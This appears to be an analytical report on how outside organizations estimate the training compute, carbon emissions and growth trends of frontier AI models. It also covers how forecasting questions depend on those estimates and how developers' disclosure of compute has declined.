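Stanford HAI used an online calculator that Lacoste, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Quantifying the Carbon Emissions of Machine Learning*. Users of the calculator, ML CO2 Impact, enter the hours of computation, the type of chip and the place. The result is the hours times the chip's rated power times the carbon emitted per kilowatt-hour. For newer chips such as the H100, Stanford HAI substituted the older A100, which has a rated power of 0.4 kilowatts instead of 0.7. It doesn't publish the sum for Grok 4, but these inputs reproduce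 its figure to the last digit:

246 million hours × 0.4 kW × 0.74 kg per kWh = 72,816 tons

Epoch AI used the H100's own rated power and added the electricity for servers, networking and cooling. It then allowed for the fact that chips draw about three-quarters of their peak power on average:

246 million hours × 0.7 kW × 2.03 × 1.2 × 0.75 × 0.49 kg per kWh = 154,000 tons

| Input | Stanford HAI | Epoch AI | Effect on Epoch AI's result |
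|---|---|---|---|
| Rated power of one chip | 0.4 kW | 0.7 kW | × 1.75 |
| Servers and networking | not included | × 2.03 | × 2.03 |
| Cooling and power conversion | not included | × 1.2 | × 1.2 |
| Average power as a share of peak | 100% | 75% | × 0.75 |
| Carbon per kWh | 0.74 kg | 0.49 kg | × 0.66 |
| All together | | | × 2.1 |

Epoch AI therefore estimates 3.2 times as much electricity as Stanford HAI, but from a cleaner source. Its figure of 0.49 kilograms is for natural gas, which supplied most of the power at xAI's data centre in Memphis. Stanford HAI's figure of 0.74 matches the highest North American value in the data of Lacoste and colleagues, which is for Iowa. Stanford HAI describes choosing regions by the location of the team, so it is unclear why this value would apply to Grok 4. The high value partly offsets Stanford HAI's low electricity estimate. With the figure for gas,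 its result would have been only 48,000 tons.

The calculation also wrongly replaces the chip without adjusting the hours, so it combines the H100's shorter running time with the A100's lower power. An H100 does about 3.2 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per hour as an A100, so A100s would have needed about 780 million hours for the same work.

Epoch AI's estimate is clearly the better one, but it isn't precise. For the power column of its database, Epoch AI uses smaller allowances, 1.82 for servers and 1.08 for cooling in 2025. With those, Grok 4's emissions come to about 124,000 tons. Both organizations' estimates would be too low if the 246 million hours leave out reinforcement learning.

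Guesses about location can matter as much as guesses about hardware. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) estimates the emissions of many models using the region that the developer reports. If the developer reports none, it uses the likely location of the developer's computers, and if that is also unknown, it uses world average emissions of 0.445 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. Because methods differ so much, *A Beginner's Guide to Power and Energy Measurement and Estimation for Computing* recommends that developers report which hardware they used and for how long, so that others can convert those figures as they see fit.

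The choice of region also affects the trend in the AI Index. Stanford HAI gives 5,184 tons for GPT-4, so emissions appear to have risen fourteenfold by Grok 4. The GPT-4 figure exactly matches the emissions from running 25,000 A100s for 90 days at 0.24 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. If those were the inputs, chip-hours rose only 4.6 times between the two models, and the rest of the increase comes from assuming that Grok 4's electricity was three times as carbon-intensive.

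## Which forecasts depend on these datasets?

Forecasters use data on training compute to predict how large training runs will become, how long they will last, how many models will pass a given compute threshold and when AI might transform the economy. Forecasting platforms later use the data to decide whether a prediction came true, so a forecast can be scored against the same estimates it was based on.

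### Why published growth rates differ

The simplest forecasts fit a line to past training compute and extend it. Analysts often give the slope as a doubling time. If training compute doubles every T months, then in a year it grows by a factor of:

2^(12 ÷ T)

| Analysis | Models covered | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 well-known systems | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5 times |
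| Lyzhov | OpenAI's list plus 7 | 2018–2020 | over 2 years | under 1.4 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 19 early models | 1952–2010 | 21.3 months | 1.5 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 72 ordinary models | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 16 very large models | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3 times |
| Epoch AI | Notable models | since 2010 | 5.6 months | 4.4 times |
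| Epoch AI | Frontier language models | since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5 times |

OpenAI's rate was so high mainly because of the models at each end of its list. Sevilla and colleagues found that in late 2015 large companies began to train models with about 100 times the compute of ordinary ones, starting with DeepMind's AlphaGo. OpenAI's list began before this jump, with AlexNet, and ended with AlphaGo's successors, so fitting a single trend line to it counts the jump as steady growth.

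OpenAI reported 300,000-fold growth in compute, which is 18.2 doublings, or 62 months at 3.4 months each. Without a one-off 100-fold jump, compute would have grown 3,000-fold in the same 62 months, which is 11.6 doublings. The doubling time would then be roughly 5.4 months, close to what Sevilla and colleagues found for ordinary models.

Lyzhov's analysis had the opposite problem because it started just after the jump. It compared AlphaGo Zero, an exceptionally large model, with the largest model three years later, and so found almost no growth.

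The growth rate for very large models is also uncertain. Sevilla and colleagues chose by intuition which models belonged in that group and justified the choice afterwards with a statistical cut-off. They warned that the slower growth might be noise. Among models that set a new record for compute, training compute grew as fast after September 2015 as before.

Extending these rates to July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, gives very different results. Growth from AlexNet at OpenAI's rate would have reached about 10^31 FLOP, more than 20,000 times the estimate for Grok 4. The rate for very large models would have raised the 2022 trend line from 8 × 10^23 to only 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a thirtieth of the estimate. Part of this shortfall comes from comparing a trend line with a record-setting model, but the rate for ordinary models, applied from the same starting point, gives 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, which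 is within a factor of four of the estimate.

### When should the first 10^27 FLOP model have appeared?

To project a date, a forecaster needs a starting figure and a growth rate:

years = ln(target ÷ start) ÷ ln(growth per year)

Grok 4 used an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, it doubles in ln(2) ÷ ln(5) = 0.43 years, or about five months, so the first model with 10^27 FLOP should have appeared around December 2025. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth rate is four to six times a year, which gives a doubling time of between 4.6 and 6 months. An error in the Grok 4 estimate matters more, since the projected date would be eight months later if the true figure were a third of the estimate.

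Fivefold annual growth from July 2025 would have brought the largest training run to 3.3 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026, but Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known run that month.

The choice of starting point explains some of this. A record-setting model usually lies above the trend line, so projecting from one tends to give a date that is too early. Growth may also have slowed. In autumn 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips. He estimated that OpenAI had started the year with about 500,000, which it also needed for experiments and serving customers. He did not expect a new pre-training run of that size until 2027.

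A developer may also have passed 10^27 FLOP and published too little for anyone to tell. The forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* assumes 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for the largest models of 2026. The largest known data centre is big enough for such a training run. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard of key figures, reports that it has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips, which could do 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilization.

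The missing estimates also affect the growth rate. According to Epoch AI, the trend for frontier language models has risen by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020. At five times a year, that increase takes 5.7 years, so if it began at the start of 2020, it ended in autumn 2025, about a year before Epoch AI updated the dashboard in November 2026. Both numbers are rounded, but they suggest that the fivefold rate mostly describes models up to 2025 and that few newer ones have contributed to it.

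Fivefold annual growth would be hard to sustain. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5 times a year, down from about six times in 2023. If the largest training run grew fivefold a year without taking longer, its share of the new chips would have to double every year.

### How long can a training run last?

Developers can get more compute from the same chips by training for longer. To measure how fast training times have grown, Epoch AI used 38 language models that were released after 2020, were among the five largest at release, and had an estimate of training time. It fitted a line to the logarithm of training time against release date and found that training time had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5.

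Epoch AI expects this growth to stop at about nine months. A developer that starts a run today commits to today's chips and algorithms. If it waits, it will have better ones but less time before the planned release. Suppose that the release date is fixed, the run lasts L years, and progress in chips and algorithms makes each day of training more valuable by a factor of e^g a year. The value of the whole run is then proportional to:

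L × e^(−gL)

This is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year and chip performance per dollar by 1.35, so:

g = ln(3) + ln(1.35) = 1.40

The best length for a training run is 1 ÷ 1.40 = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's central estimate. If training runs keep getting 1.4 times longer each year, they will reach this length in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

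The limit depends heavily on algorithmic progress, which is much harder to measure than training time. Epoch AI's range for algorithmic progress is a factor of 2 to 6 per year. The same formula gives a best training run length of 12 months at the low end of that range and less than 6 months at the high end.

Growing budgets could further shorten the limit on training runs, since a developer that waits can also buy more chips. Training costs are rising 3.5 times a year, and including that growth would reduce the best run length to 4.5 months. Epoch AI left this effect out of its main estimate because a developer can add newly bought chips during a run. That seems reasonable, but the same argument partly applies to algorithms, because a developer can use a new post-training method on a model whose pre-training started months before.

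If training times stop growing and nothing else changes, growth in training compute would fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6 times. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training. The share is closer to a fifth at more recent rates, with training time growing 1.4 times a year and compute 5 times.

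It is too early to judge the forecast, and the data may never be good enough. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 was trained for 90 to 165 days, well below the limit, but only 15% of the records in the database include a training time. The length of a run is also becoming harder to define. Beam's reinforcement learning took longer than its pre-training, and a trend that counted reinforcement learning for some models but not others would be misleading.

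### How many models will pass a threshold?

A regulator that sets a compute threshold needs to know how many models it will cover. In Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the projection starts with the largest training run of each future year. Epoch AI divides the developer's spending on hardware by the price per chip, then applies the hardware formula. For example, its inputs for early 2025 include a cluster costing $3 billion, H100s at about $36,000 each with networking, 40% utilization and 100 days of training (taking the middle of its ranges for price and utilization):

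(3 × 10^9 ÷ 36,000) chips × (990 × 10^12) FLOP/s × 0.40 × (100 × 86,400) seconds = 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP

This is close to Epoch AI's revised figure of 3.5 × 10^26 for Grok 3, which came out in February 2025.

Epoch AI next estimated how far other models would be behind the largest. It took the notable models from 2010 to 2024 and expressed each one's training compute as a fraction of the compute used in the largest run at the time. It adjusted the distribution of these fractions to fit the number of models it expected to have more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. For each year, it then drew the expected number of new models from the distribution and counted those above each threshold.

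Epoch AI ran the projection for three scenarios:

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, near the frontier | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

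Epoch AI first assumed a $300 billion cluster in the median scenario and a $2 trillion one in the aggressive scenario, but lowered both figures after calculating how much electricity all the projected training runs would need. The aggressive scenario still requires 700 gigawatts in 2030, while most forecasts of the total power supply for AI are around 100 gigawatts.

Epoch AI also tested the method on past data. Using only data up to 2022, it predicted how many new models would pass each of four high thresholds in 2024, and was off by five models on average. With data up to 2019, the average error was 8.5. These errors are small if dozens of models pass a threshold but large if only a few do. The test extrapolated training compute directly, without using the investment figures, so it did not check the first step of the projection.

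*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) makes a similar but lower projection, with a median of 81 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's projection reaches 80 about a year earlier. The paper also projects a median of 165 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 5% chance of more than 306. Its method gives 23 such models for the end of 2024, when Epoch AI's list had 24. The match is encouraging but not an independent test, because the projection uses Epoch AI's database for the size of the largest 2024 model.

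Epoch AI has since counted 33 models above 10^25 FLOP. The projection in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* implies about 45 by the end of 2025, and about 32 by the middle of the year. The newest models in the count date from mid-2025, so it matches the projection almost exactly. But the count is uncertain. Epoch AI could not rule out another 22 models, though it thought they were probably below the threshold. Of the 33 it counted, eight have no compute figure, and another six have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a small downward revision would remove them, as one already has with Inflection-2.5. The list also includes Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta was still training, and leaves out Grok 4.

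Early evidence suggests that fewer models have passed 10^26 FLOP than projected. The median scenario had ten by 2026. Epoch AI has published estimates above 10^26 FLOP for Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5, and for Claude Opus 4 only in its mid-2025 list. The projection counts a model and its post-trained successor as one, so Grok 3 and Grok 4 count once and the total is three. If the database has no others, the total is also below the conservative scenario's projection of ten by the start of 2027.

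Such a shortfall would be weak evidence of how many models developers have trained at that scale. The projection covers only models with a compute estimate, and leading developers' newest models often don't have one. Epoch AI noticed this problem at an early stage, when the number of notable models with a known compute figure had fallen slightly since 2021 and only 44 of 70 new notable models in 2023 had one. Epoch AI thought late or missing data explained most of the decline, and the aggressive scenario assumes that this explained all of it.

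### When might AI transform the economy?

Some forecasts of AI's wider effects also take training compute as an input, including the Direct Approach, a model Epoch AI released in 2023. The model uses scaling laws, the regular relationships between compute and performance, to estimate how much compute it would take to train a system that can imitate human reasoning. It then estimates when a developer will be able to afford that much, given trends in spending, chip prices and algorithms. The compute estimate is a loose upper limit, since someone might find a way to automate reasoning with less.

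Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses training compute data in two ways. It takes the cost of the largest current run, and how fast that cost is rising, as inputs. It also reduces the probability that about 10^25 FLOP is enough to transform the economy, because the largest run at the time had used that much without doing so. With Grok 4's figure, the same correction would extend to amounts 50 times as large.

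For a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Hadshar ran the model with inputs from a 2022 forecasting tournament. The participants were 80 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction, and 89 experts. Here, transformative AI counts as having arrived in a year when the world economy is more than 15% larger than in any year before.

| | Epoch AI's inputs | Experts' inputs | Superforecasters' inputs |
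|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $60 million (2023) | $60 million (2024) | $35 million (2024) |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34–91% | 6–20% | 6–11% |
| Yearly improvement in algorithms | 1.6–4.5 times | 1.4–1.7 times | 1.2–1.6 times |
| Median year of transformative AI | 2036 | 2052 | 2065 |
| Chance by 2070, from the model | 76% | 65% | 53% |
| Chance by 2070, asked directly | – | 16% | 3.75% |

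Spending growth accounted for more of the difference between the median years than any other input, and all three sets of inputs set it too low. Epoch AI later estimated spending on Grok 4 at $490 million, about eight times the 2023 figure from two years earlier. That is growth of nearly 190% a year, twice the top of Epoch AI's range. Faster spending growth makes the median year earlier if everything else stays the same, but spending can't keep tripling every year for long.

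Poor data on past growth probably influenced the tournament forecasts. Some participants argued that the cost of the largest runs had stayed around $10 million for years. One noted that a run on the earlier trend would have cost at least $200 million in 2021, while GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. If the earlier trend was OpenAI's, as seems likely, it was much too steep, and falling behind it did not mean that growth had stopped. Sevilla and colleagues describe how Lohn and Musser also projected training costs at OpenAI's growth rate in their 2022 work, and concluded that growth was unsustainable and that a slowdown might already have begun.

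Better compute data would not have settled the argument about transformative AI. With the superforecasters' own inputs, the model produced a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but the superforecasters put the chance at under 4% when asked directly. Most of them evidently didn't believe that a large amount of compute would be enough to produce it, and no dataset of training runs can show whether it would.

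### A question that Epoch AI's figures will settle

Forecasting platforms score people's probabilities once the answer is known, so each question needs a rule for deciding the answer. In *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), the RAND Forecasting Initiative asks whether anyone will train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before 1 June 2027. Forecasters give separate probabilities for American and non-American developers, and both could reach the threshold.

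The organizers use a developer's direct statement about training compute if there is one, and Epoch AI's estimate otherwise. This order makes sense because the developer knows more, but the rules don't define a direct statement. For instance, xAI's announcements gave Grok 3's compute as a multiple of Grok 2's, which can be converted to a number only with an estimate for Grok 2.

If a developer releases a model without giving its compute, the organizers at RAND Forecasting Initiative wait for Epoch AI's estimate, with no time limit. If that estimate is high enough, the question resolves as of the model's publication date, and forecasts made after that date don't count. If there are no developer statements and Epoch AI "is no longer providing estimates", the organizers consult experts or other research groups. It is less clear what happens if Epoch AI keeps estimating open models but publishes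 no figure for the model that would decide the question. Epoch AI already publishes no figure for several leading models.

Epoch AI's confidence labels don't affect how the question resolves. Suppose Epoch AI estimates a model at 8 × 10^26 FLOP and labels the record Speculative. If errors follow a bell curve, there is about a 46% chance that the model really used more than 10^27 FLOP, but it would still count as below the threshold. An equally rough estimate of 1.1 × 10^27 would count as a "Yes". Under this rule, nobody has to judge the quality of the evidence, but forecasters have to predict Epoch AI's central estimate, which may differ a good deal from the truth.

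The organizers will void the question, leaving all forecasts unscored, if a model published before it opened in September 2025 turns out to have used 10^27 FLOP. Grok 4 came out two months before the question opened, and doubling Epoch AI's estimate for that model would be enough to void it. Epoch has already revised its figure for GPT-4.5 by more than a factor of two.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative tells forecasters to filter Epoch AI's table by country. For American models, the country field must be exactly the United States, and for the others it must not include the United States. A model listed under both the United States and Britain would pass neither filter, while one listed only as "multinational" would count as non-American. This could matter for Google DeepMind, whose recent models Rahman and colleagues classed as multinational. Epoch AI also counts the base model's compute towards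 a fine-tuned model's total, so a non-American company could pass the threshold by lightly fine-tuning an American model that had already passed it.

The trend line predicted that a model would pass 10^27 FLOP about three months after the question opened. The question is still open in December 2026. Epoch AI's September figure is half of what a "Yes" resolution requires, and the higher forum estimate doesn't count toward resolution.

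### A question that lost its source

Metaculus, another forecasting platform, asked in *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) whether the government would judge that a model had been trained with at least 10^26 FLOP before 2026. The 31 forecasters put the chance at 90%. Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025, so it didn't affect their scores.

The reason was almost certainly political. On the same day, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI (see the legal alert *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO*, 2025). The order had required developers of powerful models to give the government safety test results and other information. *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that the revocation halted those requirements immediately. The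 government then had no evident reason to judge any model's training compute.

Metaculus could have left the question open until the end of 2025, instead of annulling it, and resolved it "No" if the government had made no such judgement. It did resolve a related question, *Will the FLOPs thresholds outlined in the US Executive Order* (2024), which was about whether the order's compute thresholds would change before 2025, 2027 or 2030. On the day the order was revoked, Metaculus resolved that question as "No" for 2025 and "Yes" for 2027 and 2030, evidently counting the revocation as a change.

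The forecasters may well have been right about the models themselves. By Epoch AI's estimates, Grok 3 passed 10^26 FLOP within a month of the annulment and Grok 4 was far above it by July, so a question that used those estimates would have resolved "Yes".

The 90% may also have been conditional on the rule still being in place, which would make it a much weaker prediction than it appears. Anyone who expected the question to be annulled if the order was revoked had no reason to lower their forecast to account for revocation, because they would be scored only if the order survived. Shortly before the revocation, forecasters on another question, Metaculus' *Will the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2024), gave an 89% chance that a president would revoke or substantially change the order before November 2028.

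### What a better question would specify

A question that allows several data sources can still be resolved if one becomes unavailable. This matters most for questions that run for years. Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021) opened in January 2021 and is not due to resolve fully until the end of 2030. When it opened, few people could have predicted which organizations would still be publishing estimates in 2030.

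A new version of the 10^27 FLOP question could avoid most of these problems with a few more rules:

- Training compute includes pre-training and post-training, with the attempts generated during reinforcement learning. It excludes experiments and the compute used to write synthetic data.
- A fine-tuned model counts only if the developer's own additional training passes the threshold.
- A developer's statement counts if it gives a number of operations, or enough details to calculate one. A multiple of another model's compute does not count.
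- Without such a statement, the organizers use the central estimate in a copy of Epoch AI's file that they save and publish on a fixed date, such as six months after the deadline. Later revisions change nothing.
- If that copy has no figure for a model that might have passed the threshold, three named experts each give a probability, and the median decides the answer.
- A model belongs to the country where its developer has its headquarters.

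The six-month delay gives Epoch AI time to add the figure. The rule on synthetic data is more debatable, but forecasters can work with either choice if they know it in advance.

The organizers could also drop the threshold and ask forecasters to predict the largest training compute figure in the saved file, with a range. If the answer is 10^27 FLOP, a forecast of 9 × 10^26 would then score almost as well as one of 10^27. Forecasters would still have to predict how large the models will be and which ones Epoch AI will be able to make compute estimates for.

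## Is the underlying information disappearing?

Developers no longer publish most of the information needed to estimate training compute for the largest models. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times for several of their most compute-intensive models. Some developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, still publish enough to calculate training compute, but their models are much smaller. The gaps are therefore among the largest models, which matter most to forecasters and regulators.

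### From GPT-3 to the models of 2026

In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI gave the model's training compute as 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. It also gave the numbers of parameters and tokens, so readers could check the total:

6 × (175 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it wrote in the technical report that it would give no details of the model's size, hardware, training compute, data or training method.

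Smaller developers still publish the details needed to estimate training compute. *ImportAI 449* (Clark, 2026) describes Covenant 72B, which about 20 separate groups trained together over the internet, each with eight Nvidia B200 chips. Its developer gives the number of training tokens, and the model uses all its parameters for every token, so the standard formula works.

| Model | Year | Active parameters | Tokens | Hardware | Compute by counting (FLOP) |
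|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | V100s, number not given | 3.2 × 10^23 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | not published | not published | not published | – |
| Llama 2-70B | 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 1.7 million A100-hours | 8.4 × 10^23 |
| Covenant 72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | about 160 B200s | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Beam | 2026 | 23.4 billion | 23.8 trillion | 6,144 GB300s for 21.9 days | 3.3 × 10^24 |

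Grok 4 used about 150 times as much compute as Beam, if Epoch AI's estimate is right.

For the leading closed models, outsiders now depend largely on remarks by executives, such as Dario Amodei's comment on the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Executives can choose which details to give, and they seldom explain exactly what those details cover. In April 2026, the blogger alby13 (2026) reported Elon Musk's statement that xAI's largest model in training had 10 trillion parameters and would take about two months to pre-train. Those two numbers are not enough to estimate training compute with either of the usual formulas, because one also requires the active parameters and tokens, and the other requires the number of chips.

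Training code has become scarcer too. It can reveal details that affect a compute estimate, such as number format and context length. In 2020, about as many notable models came with open-source training code as without any. In 2025, Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models, of which four came with open-source training code and 80 without any.

### Why developers withhold it

In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of large models as its reasons for withholding training compute and other details. The safety argument is stronger for a model's design and training methods than for its training compute, since nobody could work out how to build the model from the compute total alone. The total could still help a competitor, who could combine it with the model's test scores to estimate roughly how efficiently the developer trains. It also gives a good idea of the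 budget for the developer's next model.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) suggests that companies have invested so much in computing power that they now treat it as a competitive advantage. It also points to copyright lawsuits, which discourage companies from describing their training data. This affects compute estimates too, because companies that withhold details about their data often withhold the number of training tokens.

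Some companies had other reasons for declining to take part in the index. One did not consider itself an AI developer, one was too busy, and one thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a company that sells to businesses. The last reason is hard to accept, because the three highest-scoring companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses.

IBM and Writer published everything the index asked about compute, so disclosure is possible. They probably have less to lose by disclosing than a frontier developer would. IBM put the cost of the final pre-training run of its 8-billion-parameter Granite model at $2 million, a figure that would change few competitors' plans. Epoch AI estimates $490 million for Grok 4.

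### What the Transparency Index found

Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of whether a company discloses a particular fact about its main model or its practices. Seven companies submitted reports. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers searched public documents with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each indicator independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then challenge their scores, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

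Nine of the indicators are about compute. They cover the compute, duration, hardware, energy, carbon emissions and water use of the final training run, the total compute including research, how compute is divided among the company's teams, and the name of the compute provider.

| Companies | Compute indicators met, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer | 9 |
| DeepSeek | 4 |
| AI21 Labs, Meta | 2 |
| Alibaba, Amazon, Google, xAI | 1 |
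| Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI | 0 |

Even the single points provide little information. Nine companies named their compute provider, and exactly nine scored any points, so Alibaba, Amazon, Google and xAI must have earned their only point this way. Alibaba, Amazon and Google are large cloud providers and were presumably naming themselves.

The average score on all 100 indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025, but much of the fall comes from changes in the index. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made several others stricter. They also added four companies, which averaged 21.5 points. Without those companies, the 2025 average would have been 49 and the fall about half as large. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that some companies did become much less open by this measure, with Meta's score falling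 from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. IBM and Writer improved.

AI21 Labs provides a clearer sign of decline in compute disclosure. In 2024 it reported 6.0 × 10^23 FLOP for its model, along with its energy use and emissions, but in 2025 it reported none of these. Several companies revealed their training compute and hardware for the first time in the reports they wrote for the 2024 edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report then fell from 74% to 30%, according to the 2025 edition. That edition, published in December, is still the latest and covers each company's flagship model as of May 2025, so nobody has scored the leading models of 2026 in the same way.

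The compute scores understate what outsiders can work out. Only IBM and Writer published the compute of their final training runs, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta disclosed the size of their training data. Anyone can find the number of active parameters in those models from the downloadable files and use the two figures to estimate training compute. Outsiders can therefore know the training compute of five of the 13 companies fairly well. The other eight include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which together trained nearly all the largest models on Epoch AI's list.

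Open weights don't guarantee that these details will stay available. AI21 Labs released its model's weights but not the size of its dataset, and Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. None of the 16 major open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the full account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. However, a compute estimate needs only one detail about the data, the token count.

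### How missing figures distort a trend

Wan and colleagues point out that the companies that disclose least are those whose models probably used the most compute, based on Epoch AI's estimates. The remaining models therefore may not give the right growth rate, as they roughly would if developers withheld figures at random.

Suppose that half of all notable models in 2025 used 10^26 FLOP and the other half 10^25, and that training compute in both groups grew fivefold by 2026. Suppose also that figures are available for every 2025 model but only for the smaller 2026 models. The average exponent in the available data would rise from 25.5 to 25.7, which implies growth of 1.6 times instead of 5. If the larger models were still missing in 2027, measured growth would return to 5 times, because the data for both 2026 and 2027 would cover only the smaller models. The measured average would still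 be about three times too low.

Fitting a line over a longer period makes the problem harder to notice. If compute really grew fivefold every year from 2020 to 2026, but the average for the last year was too low by the same half order of magnitude, the fitted growth rate would be 4.4 times a year. If the averages for the last two years were both too low by that amount, it would be 4.1. Both rates are inside Epoch AI's published interval of 4 to 6, so an analyst could easily mistake the change for noise.

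Information on parameter counts may already be disappearing. In the AI Index charts, the highest reported counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years, and Stanford HAI thinks missing data probably hides some growth. Some of the flattening could be real, since OpenAI seems to have moved back to a smaller model after GPT-4.5, but the charts don't show how much.

Comparisons between countries can go wrong in the same way. Stanford HAI reports that American models still use more compute than Chinese ones, but adds that it cannot fully confirm this for recent years because American developers have not reported their compute. If Chinese developers keep publishing token counts while estimates for American models stop, China will appear to be catching up whether or not it is.

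### Have the largest runs stopped growing?

Grok 4, released in July 2025, is still the largest training run that Epoch AI has named, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The summary page with this figure mentions a tool from September 2026, but part of the page is out of date. It lists the largest data centre as equivalent to 700,000 H100 chips, less than half the size of the largest on Epoch AI's November dashboard, so the Grok 4 entry could be out of date too. However, none of the ten items dated between 4 November and 3 December in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* announces a larger run.

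If record training compute grew fivefold a year for the 17 months after Grok 4, it would reach 4.9 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026, or between 3.6 and 6.3 × 10^27 across Epoch AI's interval for the growth rate. The largest known run used about a tenth of that.

There are good reasons to think growth really did slow in 2025. OpenAI was short of chips, as Josh You explained to Transformer, and reinforcement learning offered similar gains with much less compute. Neither reason depends on what developers disclosed about their latest models.

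The argument is weaker for 2026. By Lee's figures, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete nearly one training run the size of Grok 4's every month by December 2025. Larger sites have opened since, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that compute spending is growing 4 times a year at Anthropic and 3 times a year at OpenAI. It would be surprising if no developer had passed Grok 4's training compute by now. But developers may still not have reached 5 × 10^27 FLOP, which would take every chip in the largest known data centre about 100 days.

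In 2025, Epoch AI predicted that OpenAI would probably train GPT-6 on more compute than it used for GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and Epoch AI has tested both, but its recent posts include no estimate of their training compute. The prediction may well have been right, but outsiders can't check it without a compute figure.

Other evidence could help to tell a slowdown from a lack of information:

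- **Prices.** GPT-4.5's price per token, many times that of GPT-4o, suggested a much larger model. A similar jump would point to another large run. Stable prices would prove little, because a developer can also spend compute on more tokens or more reinforcement learning without making the model more expensive to run.
- **Developers that still publish.** If large training runs had stopped paying off, these developers should have stopped scaling up too. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Beam both used less compute than Llama 3.1 405B did in 2024, which fits a slowdown, but their developers also have much smaller budgets than OpenAI or Google.
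- **Time.** Josh You expected the first pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP in 2027, and the largest data centre could do one in about three weeks at 40% utilization. If Epoch AI still has no figure that high at the end of that year, a shortage of chips will be a poor explanation.

One developer's disclosure of the compute for a 2026 model would be better evidence than all of these.

### Can outsiders manage without disclosure?

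Stanford HAI is more optimistic about data on compute than about data on parameters. It argues that training compute "can be estimated independently", and its compute chart keeps rising after the parameter chart levels off. The argument has some merit because large training runs need chips, electricity and money, all of which leave traces, and a rough figure is often enough for a chart that covers many orders of magnitude.

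Developers sometimes publish other figures from which training compute can be estimated. Meta reported emissions of 1,999 tons of CO2-equivalent for training Llama 4. At the world average of 0.445 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, that implies 4.5 million kilowatt-hours of electricity. If Meta counted only the rated power of its H100s, this equals 6.4 million chip-hours, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilization. The emissions figure may cover more than one model, and Meta's electricity may be cleaner or dirtier than average, but the estimate is probably within a factor of three of the true value.

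Musk's comments on the 10-trillion-parameter model allow a much rougher estimate. alby13 reports that xAI was training seven models at once at its Colossus 2 site, which Epoch AI now credits with the power of 1.5 million H100s. If the largest model had the whole site for 60 days at 40% utilization, its pre-training would take:

(1.5 × 10^6) chips × (60 × 86,400) seconds × (989 × 10^12) FLOP/s × 0.40 = 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP

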